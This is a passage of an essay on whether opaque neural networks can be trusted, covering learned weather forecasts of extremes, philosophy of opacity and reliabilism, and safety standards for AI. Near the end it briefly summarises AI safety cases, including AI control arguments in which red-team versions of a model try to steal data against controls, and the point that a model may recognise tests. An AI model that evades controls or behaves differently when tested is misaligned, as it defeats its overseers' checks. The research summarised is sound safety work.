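where k is the angle the wave advances from one grid point to the next. The factor is nearly 1 for long waves and 0 for a wave that flips sign at every point, so this kernel is a low-pass filter. The kernel (−¼, ½, −¼) has the factor ½ − ½ cos k and does the opposite. Subel and colleagues found that the trained kernels were combinations of low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters, all of which physicists use routinely.

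They then used the filters to explain how a network adapts to a new flow. In one test, the new flow had a Reynolds number 100 times higher, and the original network got the energy of the small eddies wrong. Retraining a single layer with a tenth of the original data fixed this. Retraining the second layer worked best in all three of the team's tests, although the usual advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output. In one of the tests, retraining the tenth layer achieved almost nothing. Retraining the second layer turned a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, which were necessary because the large-scale part of the network's output had to change.

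This explanation is useful but partial. Subel and colleagues say that what the whole network has learned is still hard to understand, because the network has so many weights and non-linear steps. In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025), Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same types of filter in networks trained on simulated ocean turbulence, whether the flow consisted of round eddies or long jets, so the types alone do not reveal which flow a network was trained on. The Fourier method did help to locate a failure. When a network was given an unfamiliar flow, its activity was too weak from the early layers onwards, which made its output too weak, and retraining one layer largely corrected this.

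### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is the best comparison because networks and solvers predict the same days. A physics-based forecast starts by combining recent observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. A solver then solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture in short time steps, using approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes.

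A learned model usually starts from the same estimate, but a network replaces the solver. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Its output becomes its next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 forward passes. Developers train most such models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Learned forecasts are therefore not independent of the solvers they compete with. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

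The first successful models produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of 40 has one of 50. The forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore a temperature that will not occur, and it doesn't show that the high could reach 40.

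Newer models produce an ensemble. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where y is the observed value and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. In the same example, an ensemble split evenly between 30 and 40 scores 2.5 whichever occurs, while a single forecast of 35 scores 5.

### Record heat

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three single-forecast AI models with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' (ECMWF) high-resolution run in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever a place exceeded its own 1979–2017 extreme for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, with neighbouring grid cells counted separately.

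The learned models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model across all weather on land, but the physics-based model was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in October that this comparison was unfair because it compared forecasts of an average with a single physically possible outcome. They instead compared ensembles, using 2022 temperatures over land. The learned models were the operational systems WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, based on the research models GenCast and FGN. The table also includes a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a statistical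 correction fitted to its past errors.

| | ECMWF ensemble | With correction | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in predicting whether a heat record occurs, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

Both learned systems did better than ECMWF's raw ensemble on every measure, and their probabilities were closer to observed frequencies. Heat records occurred 48 percent more often than the raw ensemble predicted, but 3 percent less often than WeatherNext 2 predicted. The simple correction achieved over half of the learned models' improvement in CRPS, so part of their advantage probably comes from removing persistent local errors.

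The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The table uses ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the learned systems no longer had a consistent lead on records. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 predicted whether records would occur 10 percent better three days ahead and 19 percent better three and a half days ahead. However, half of the station records were hotter than any member of the learned ensembles predicted.

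These results largely resolve the objection for heat, although they cover only one variable, one year and an older, coarser version of the ECMWF ensemble. The earlier study still applies to single forecasts from models trained on squared error.

### Storms missing from the training data

A local record may not be new to a network, since hotter weather may have occurred elsewhere in its training data. Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test by deleting storms from the data before training. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets. The first dataset was complete, the second lacked every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, and the third lacked the same number of other samples. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth lacked them only in the North Atlantic.

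The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 by the study's definition, a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in ERA5. Networks trained on the complete data predicted the storms' strength fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Removing unrelated samples from the training data made little difference. Networks trained without the strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa at the lowest, and they predicted that storms already very strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. The output contained no sign of the error. The networks' average scores for global weather were also nearly identical, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

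Networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better there, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the storms. They had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. GraphCast, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. They suggest it may have learned from similar weather in other regions.

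Newer models have improved on cyclones, although none of the studies discussed here repeats the deletion experiment on them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while ECMWF's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 percent. Position is easier to learn because large-scale winds steer the storms, and those winds are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but not on rare sudden turns.

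One remedy is to add artificial extremes to the training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it towards the American coast. Hurricane Sandy made a similar turn in 2012, and the artificial storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such storms are useful training examples only if the model that produces them is realistic at those extremes.

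### Physical balance and tiny errors

Weather networks offer a check that chatbots lack, because their outputs should obey known physical relations. Away from the ground, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre requires the surface to rise outwards by about 5.4 metres per kilometre.

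The strong storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Networks trained on the complete data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the failed forecasts were mainly due to the missing examples, not the missing balance. A network can therefore predict a storm's pressure fairly well even when its predicted winds and pressures are inconsistent with each other.

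Chalumeau and colleagues found better agreement in newer models. Once they accounted for the weak winds, the operational models reproduced the relation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure found in the reference data. This test is looser because it uses only two numbers per storm at each moment instead of the whole wind field.

Another test is whether a learned model reproduces the growth of tiny errors. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow quickly and then spread to larger scales. Pangu-Weather and other early models did not reproduce the rapid growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they spread errors to larger scales correctly but still captured the fast initial growth poorly.

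This matters for ensembles built by slightly changing the starting conditions, because members that stay too close together make a forecast look more certain than it is. GenCast and FGN also add randomness inside the model, which may be why WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 can give reliable probabilities for heat despite this weakness. The weakness is more serious for a scientist using a learned model to find out how far ahead the weather can be predicted at all.

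### What the track record covers

Forecasters trust learned models because their forecasts have been checked against the actual weather, even though no one can interpret the models' weights. Weather services have checked forecasts daily for decades, so the methods, archives and rival forecasts needed to test the networks already existed. The networks have a shorter record, since a model trained on data up to 2017 can be tested fairly only on later years.

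The test period is long enough to evaluate forecasts of ordinary weather, but it contains too few of the strongest storms. Even if a model had predicted all 20 of the Category 5 test storms correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, according to the formula for failure-free tests at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 storms, or 90 years at the same frequency, and the climate would change in the meantime.

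Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned weather models in parallel. If one predicts a Category 5 storm and the other a Category 3, forecasters know that at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative because both models usually start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, and an error in that estimate can affect both forecasts.

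## Whether an opaque method can be shown to be reliable

Weather forecasters rely on networks that nobody can interpret, and philosophers of science disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify relying on them. The dispute began over computer simulations, before deep learning became successful.

### What people cannot follow

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that nobody can directly inspect most of the steps in many computer simulations. He later defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. He called it essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all.

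Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret these elements as the steps of a justification, which a person must be able to access and check in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could do this for a program that prints "hello world". A person who checked one multiplication per second would need about 32,000 years to check a calculation with a trillion multiplications.

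The definition of opacity refers to a person and a time, so a process can become less opaque. For example, the modular addition network was opaque to everyone until Nanda and colleagues found the cosines it uses.

Neural networks raise a further problem. Florian Boge distinguished in 2022 between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned (explained in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). Suppose a network learns to recognise cancer in medical images. A developer could record every training step and still not know whether the network detects tumours or a marking that one hospital adds to its cancer patients' images. In a simulation, by contrast, programmers decide in advance which number stands for temperature and which for pressure.

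Humphreys feared that machine learning could push people out of the centre of science. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) considers this too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of these systems. Ratti measures control by whether a method meets a discipline's standards and whether a scientist can explain how it reached its result. Both are matters of degree, and a method might meet the standards well but still be hard to explain.

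### Reliability without explanation

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck is no reason to expect another.

Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call it computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. They name four sources of evidence for this:

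- verification and validation, which they consider stronger evidence than expert opinion;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share;
- the history of successes and failures with the techniques involved;
- expert knowledge, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The predicted peak times agreed closely, which is a reason to trust them, but the second simulation put the share of the population infected 5 to 10 percent higher.

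Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also require evidence that these sources are reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers, for instance, is only as reliable as the program that generates them. They admit they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends. In practice, scientists usually stop at something they can check without the method in question, such as a measurement.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medical AI. They doubt that a second program can make an opaque one trustworthy by explaining it. If the second program draws a heat map of the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, a doctor still needs a reason to believe the map is accurate, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. This objection is weaker when researchers test an explanation by intervening in the network, as Anthropic's team did when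 it replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones and the network output "Sacramento".

Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as additional evidence of reliability. At one point they call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that commentators worried most about the merits of reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency. *Beyond transparency* (2025) nevertheless restates that the justification comes from evidence external to the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the position more cautiously, with reliability giving users only "defeasible reasons" to act on a result, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

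The main objection is that a method's record is weak evidence of how it will perform under new conditions. Suppose a network has diagnosed 9,000 scans at one hospital with 98 percent accuracy and 1,000 at another with 80 percent. Its overall accuracy is 96.2 percent, which would mislead a doctor at the second hospital. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies in this way, and mention that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Durán and Formanek also warn against moving a successful method to a completely different field.

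"Most of the time" also doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. A program that calculates chemotherapy doses correctly 99 percent of the time fits the definition, but it would get the dose wrong for 100 of every 10,000 patients.

### Scorzato's argument

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that successful predictions alone can never justify trust in a model. Scorzato starts by distinguishing statistical from systematic errors. Statistical errors follow a known probability distribution, so scientists can calculate their size. Systematic errors are all the others, such as those from a distorted instrument or a wrong model.

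Suppose a kitchen scale has a random error of 1 gram and also reads 5 grams too high. Averaging 100 weighings reduces the random error to 0.1 grams but leaves the 5-gram error, which the cook can't detect from the readings alone. To find it, the cook needs a reference weight and has to assume that the weight is correct.

Every error estimate therefore rests on assumptions, and more data cannot replace them. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line y = x, but they also lie on every curve of the form

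y = x + cx(x − 1)(x − 2)

At x = 3 this equals 3 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. Someone who predicts 3 has assumed that the simplest curve is the right one. The same trick works for more points, with a longer formula.

Scorzato then compares the assumptions behind established scientific models with those behind deep networks. Established models use a few assumptions to cover many phenomena, and scientists in other fields have tested many of those assumptions. Scientists can also usually state in measurable terms where a model applies. A deep network's predictions depend on all its weights, or on its training data and starting weights, and nobody has found simple rules for which of these details matter. Its developers can seldom specify in measurable terms which inputs it is suited to.

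To judge how uncertain a prediction is, scientists compare it with what other reasonable models predict. For an established model, they mostly agree on which alternatives to consider. But a deep network has countless alternatives of similar complexity, so Scorzato concludes that its error is hard even to define. People can judge a model's reliability only if it is interpretable enough for them to review its assumptions.

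Scorzato agrees with the reliabilists that nobody needs to follow every step of a calculation. Physicists cannot follow the millions of operations in a simulation, but a few equations determine them all. Scorzato instead judges a model by its epistemic complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest statement of all its assumptions in terms that connect to measurable quantities. A model with lower epistemic complexity is more interpretable.

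If a theory's quantities didn't have to be measurable, people could make any theory short by inventing a word for it. For example, they could describe a network that separates cats from dogs by the rule "dog if ξ is above ½", where ξ is the network's own final score. Scorzato rejects this description because ξ is not measurable. A change to an image too small for a person to see can move the score from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog", and a measurable quantity should not change that much in response to such a small difference.

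This part of the argument is incomplete. Scorzato acknowledges ruling out only one short description of a network, and others may exist, as they did for modular addition. The objection to ξ also depends on there being images that cause such jumps. If developers could build a network without any, the argument would not rule out counting it as simple, even if it had just as many weights.

A more important problem is that Scorzato treats a success rate on test data as an estimate that is valid only if the model is valid. The 3/N bound on a failure rate holds for any network, however complex, as long as the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution in use and someone can recognise failures. A formal proof does not require the network to be interpretable either.

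Scorzato's argument is much stronger when conditions change. The weather networks trained without strong cyclones scored well on average, and nothing in their output showed that their forecasts for those storms were wrong. Simple models can also fail in new conditions, as Newton's laws did after more than two centuries of successful tests. But physicists could state what Newton's laws assumed, which made it easier to work out what to change.

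### Images of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of reliabilism using a case where nobody can check the answer directly. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. Its data have large gaps, so very different images can fit them, and algorithms fill the gaps using assumptions such as smoothness. An image from the 2018 observations of the black hole in the galaxy M87 was published only in 2024, and machine learning could speed up the analysis.

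Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

| Condition | What researchers must do |
|---|---|
| Varied training data | Include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities |
| Bias tracking | Study and record the biases that their choices introduce |
| Benchmarking | Test the method where other methods have already given results |
| Robustness | Compare its results with those of independent methods |

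Astronomers always need varied data and bias tracking. With benchmarking, these are enough for monitoring a known black hole at a resolution they have used before. For sharper images or other new conditions, astronomers also need agreement between independent methods.

A study of about a million simulated galaxies shows the danger of narrow training data. A network could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 percent. But networks trained on either of two families of simulations failed on the other.

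Doboszewski and Elder give a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images as an example of a trustworthy opaque method. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a network, which then found 2,487 more candidates. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them without needing to know how the network recognised a trail. Almost a third of the candidates were not confirmed, so the final list is reliable largely because astronomers checked it. Checking the candidates also does not show how many asteroids the network missed.

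Even a well-understood method needs to be checked against independent evidence. PRIMO, an algorithm that produced a sharper image of M87's black hole, does not use a deep network, and researchers generally do not consider it opaque. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details tend to accompany which coarse shapes. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the added detail, because no independent evidence confirms it. PRIMO's agreement with the original image is weak evidence that PRIMO is reliable, since both use the same observations and PRIMO's simulations assume a black hole mass based partly on the original analysis.

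Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These simulations calculate how hot, magnetised gas moves in the black hole's gravity. The telescope's scientists compared them with eleven observed properties, including the size of the source and how much it varies. None of the standard models matched all eleven. Six less conventional models did at first, but each failed at least one test when the scientists ran the simulations for longer.

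Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot tell what caused the failures, not merely because the simulations failed. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, or numerical errors may have distorted the results. Their use of the term fits the philosopher Eric Winsberg's broader account of opacity, in which modellers do not fully understand which features explain a model's successes and failures.

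The case is awkward for Scorzato, because scientists know the equations behind the simulations and still cannot find the fault. Scorzato could reply that they at least have possible causes to check, such as the treatment of electron temperatures and the initial magnetic field, while a developer whose network fails may have only its weights to examine. The published images of Sagittarius A* do not depend on the simulations, but a network trained on the simulations could inherit their errors.

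### Discovery and justification

Scorzato makes an exception for networks used to discover something rather than to justify a claim, a distinction that Duede applied to AI in 2023. This exception brings the two sides closer together. For example, a chemist can use a network to suggest molecules and then test them in a laboratory. The test has to be reliable, but the network only has to make good suggestions often enough.

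Suppose that 1 percent of the suggested molecules work. Then 300 independent suggestions have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that works. If the laboratory test passes every molecule that works and no others, the chemist can trust whatever passes. If it also passes 1 percent of the molecules that don't work, about half of those that pass won't work. The Navier–Stokes proofs follow the same pattern, with a proof checker in place of the laboratory test.

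Both sides can therefore accept an opaque network when an independent check exists. Scorzato points out that systems that must act in real time often have no practical check, and that checking a network's suggestions is not enough when people need to know how much it has missed.

Without a check, reliabilists must assume that new cases resemble the old ones in every way that affects the network's output. People who do not know what the network has learned have little reason to assume this. A cancer classifier that relies on one hospital's markings may have an excellent record there and fail elsewhere.

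Developers could deal with this without a full explanation of the network by removing the markings from some images and seeing whether the diagnoses change. A second hospital could also test the network on a sample of its own patients, but it would need a way to establish the right diagnosis without the network. If its own experts are less accurate than the network, it may have to wait for biopsies or to see how the disease progresses.

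## What safety standards require and which evidence can meet it

Regulators have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough before a product has been in use for years. Some standards set a maximum failure rate, others prescribe how engineers must work, and many do both.

### Targets for failure rates

The best-known safety target comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how makers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough, which requires failures with worse effects to be rarer.

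| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately and comes from rough arithmetic done for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave all systems together an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them. With 1,000 kinds, an aircraft could meet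 the target for each and still exceed the total allowance tenfold. The target therefore limits the total risk only if engineers can list the ways a system can fail.

The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and the calculation is not enough if experience shows that the catastrophe can happen.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety functions in industrial equipment, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time someone needs it. For one that acts often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. A glossary by the engineering software company itemis gives the ranges:

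| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs expresses safety integrity level 4 for rarely used functions as at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once a year, that means at most one dangerous failure every 10,000 years on average.

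### Why software gets a process instead of a number

These numbers apply to random hardware failures, as itemis points out. For example, valves stick after years of wear, and engineers can count how often. A program with a wrong formula gives the wrong answer every time the same conditions arise, and IEC 61508 addresses such faults by setting requirements for how engineers develop the software.

Aviation does much the same. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex systems, whose states can't all be tested, it accepts "development assurance", in which engineers identify all the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more severe. Makers of flight software therefore do not normally measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, because Butler and Finelli calculated that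 this would take an impractical amount of testing. Development assurance does not establish the failure rate either.

This approach works badly for learned weights. Suppose a system must warn the pilot if the wheels are still up below 500 feet. A programmer writes a line that compares the height with 500, and a reviewer can trace the line to the requirement and notice if the number is mistakenly 5,000. If a network learns the rule from examples, the threshold depends on many weights, and no reviewer can tell whether a weight of 0.37 is correct. For a task like recognising a runway, nobody can write down complete requirements, so the training examples have to stand in for them.

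Coverage testing, which checks that the tests have run every part of a program, is also much less useful for neural networks. A network's program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of tests can run every line. Counting how many patterns of active neurons the tests cover would be more informative, but even 300 neurons allow far too many patterns to test.

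Development assurance still works for the ordinary code that runs a network. The FAA notes that a very complex system can have a short list of possible malfunctions. For example, a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, can give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting. Engineers could make such a list for a network and design the rest of the aircraft to tolerate each malfunction on it. The safety argument would then depend less on the network's weights and more on the rest of the aircraft's equipment.

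### Evidence in proportion to risk

Regulators ask whether a computer model used in medicine is credible enough for a particular decision. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for assessing this in simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which applies to models based on physics or other first principles.

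A manufacturer starts with a precise question, such as whether a metal implant will resist fatigue under the worst load it is likely to meet. It then describes the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Next, it rates the model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the evidence should be. At the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan gave the example of laboratory tests, which can use anything from a single sample to a statistically meaningful number.

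The agency recommends code verification (looking for bugs), calculation verification (also called solution verification) and validation for every model. Pathmanathan's (2024) slides, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, list standalone data-driven models as outside the guidance, so the guidance does not cover a neural network that works without a physical model.

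The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies part of the method to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It takes the question of interest, the context of use and the risk rating from V&V 40. The next four steps are to plan the evidence, collect it, document it and decide whether the model is adequate.

In one of the agency's examples, a company wants an AI model to decide which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction and the model alone makes the decision, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks the amount of liquid in vials of an injected drug. A mistake could do serious harm here too, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is only medium.

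The FDA asks for test data that are independent of the training data, confidence intervals on all performance figures, and stricter criteria for riskier models, but it sets no numerical threshold. If the drug company's model labels 300 independent test patients as low risk and none has the reaction, the reaction rate among such patients is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 such patients without a reaction, far more than an early trial usually enrols.

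The AI guidance has no counterpart to calculation verification. Developers have to check their code and may need to show that results are repeatable, but they don't have to estimate discretisation error, because a forward pass has none. Nearly all the evidence that a model is reliable therefore has to come from validation.

Validation can go out of date, so the FDA recommends that developers monitor a model in use when its inputs may change, and repeat some of the tests if its performance changes. If the evidence is too weak for the risk, developers can collect more, add other safeguards, or reduce the model's influence by combining its output with other evidence, as the vial manufacturer did.

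The FDA's AI guidance is not binding, and in mid-2026 the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have since raised doubts about how fast the agency's plans will move, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In November the FDA (2026) said a key priority was a regulatory framework for AI, which US federal agencies now call "super intelligence". RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is also considering a competency-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI.

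### Aircraft, cars and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in adapting development assurance to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper introduces "learning assurance", which adds steps for data and training to the usual process. An applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the data represent them, and tests the trained network, then the version that will run on the aircraft. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones. The agency also asks applicants to quantify how well performance will carry over to new data. Generalisation bounds are one way to do this, but a test on independent data usually gives a tighter limit. In November 2025 the agency proposed a first set of formal rules based on this work.

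Carmakers have separate standards for faults and for harm that occurs without a fault, as when a working camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI. It calls for safety requirements for the data as well as the model, and for a structured argument to support developers' claims. Like the aviation paper, it mainly describes good development practice and good evidence, and neither document includes a method for showing that a network meets a target like 10⁻⁹ per hour.

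The EU AI Act is broader and less precise. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply. European standards bodies were still drafting them in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

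### Safety cases for general models

None of these rules suits a general model with no fixed task. For the most capable models, developers and government institutes have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four main arguments for AI: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even without controls, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability weakens as models improve, and the argument from good behaviour is hard to support with tests that a model can recognise as tests.

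The conclusions are usually qualitative. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible, and gave no failure probability. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) comes closer to giving one. It describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that a model will not steal data. A team builds versions of the model that try to steal data in a test, and the developer uses the results to predict the probability of theft in real use. The prediction holds only if the team has brought out the model's full ability and the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test.

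Confidence in the whole argument is harder still to express as a number. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for a safety case about cyberattacks. They found it difficult, although the attempt itself could improve the case. Confidence also falls as the number of required claims grows. If a case needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each, the assessor can be only about 60 percent sure of them all, assuming the doubts are independent.

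Even a small doubt about an argument also keeps it from supporting a very low failure rate. Suppose a developer argues that a system fails once in a billion uses, and an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the real rate is one in 10,000. The assessor should expect about one failure in a million uses, a thousand times the claimed rate.

### One network, two targets

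Suppose a network uses a camera to decide whether a landing site is clear. It is allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses (10⁻⁴) on a small delivery drone, but only once in a billion (10⁻⁹) on a passenger aircraft.

| Evidence | Target of 10⁻⁴ | Target of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without a failure, at 95 percent confidence | 30,000 | 3 billion |
| Formal proof for a region of inputs | Inputs may fall outside it once in 10,000 uses | Inputs may fall outside it once in a billion uses |
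| Estimates calculated from the weights | No proven method for trained networks | No proven method for trained networks |
| Measurements of internal mechanisms | Can suggest what to test, but give no bound | Can suggest what to test, but give no bound |

The drone's developer could run 30,000 tests, if they are independent, resemble real use and have reliable answers to check the results against. The aircraft would need 3 billion tests, which would take about 82 years at 100,000 landings a day.

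A formal proof could do better, but showing that inputs leave the region it covers only once in a billion uses would again take 3 billion samples. Engineers can avoid this by having the system check each input and switch to a fallback, such as aborting the landing, when the input lies outside the region. If inputs fall outside the region once in 10,000 uses and the fallback fails in at most one in 100,000 of those cases, the combined failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per use. About 30,000 ordinary inputs and 300,000 tests of the fallback would support those two figures, each with 95 percent confidence. Multiplying the rates doesn't require assuming independence, because engineers test the fallback in the situations where it has to work. However, the proof requires a property that can be stated formally, and nobody can define "the site is clear" in terms of pixels.

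Restricting the network to daylight and a single landing site would make it easier to match the tests to real use and to build a proved region, but it would not change the 30,000 or the 3 billion.

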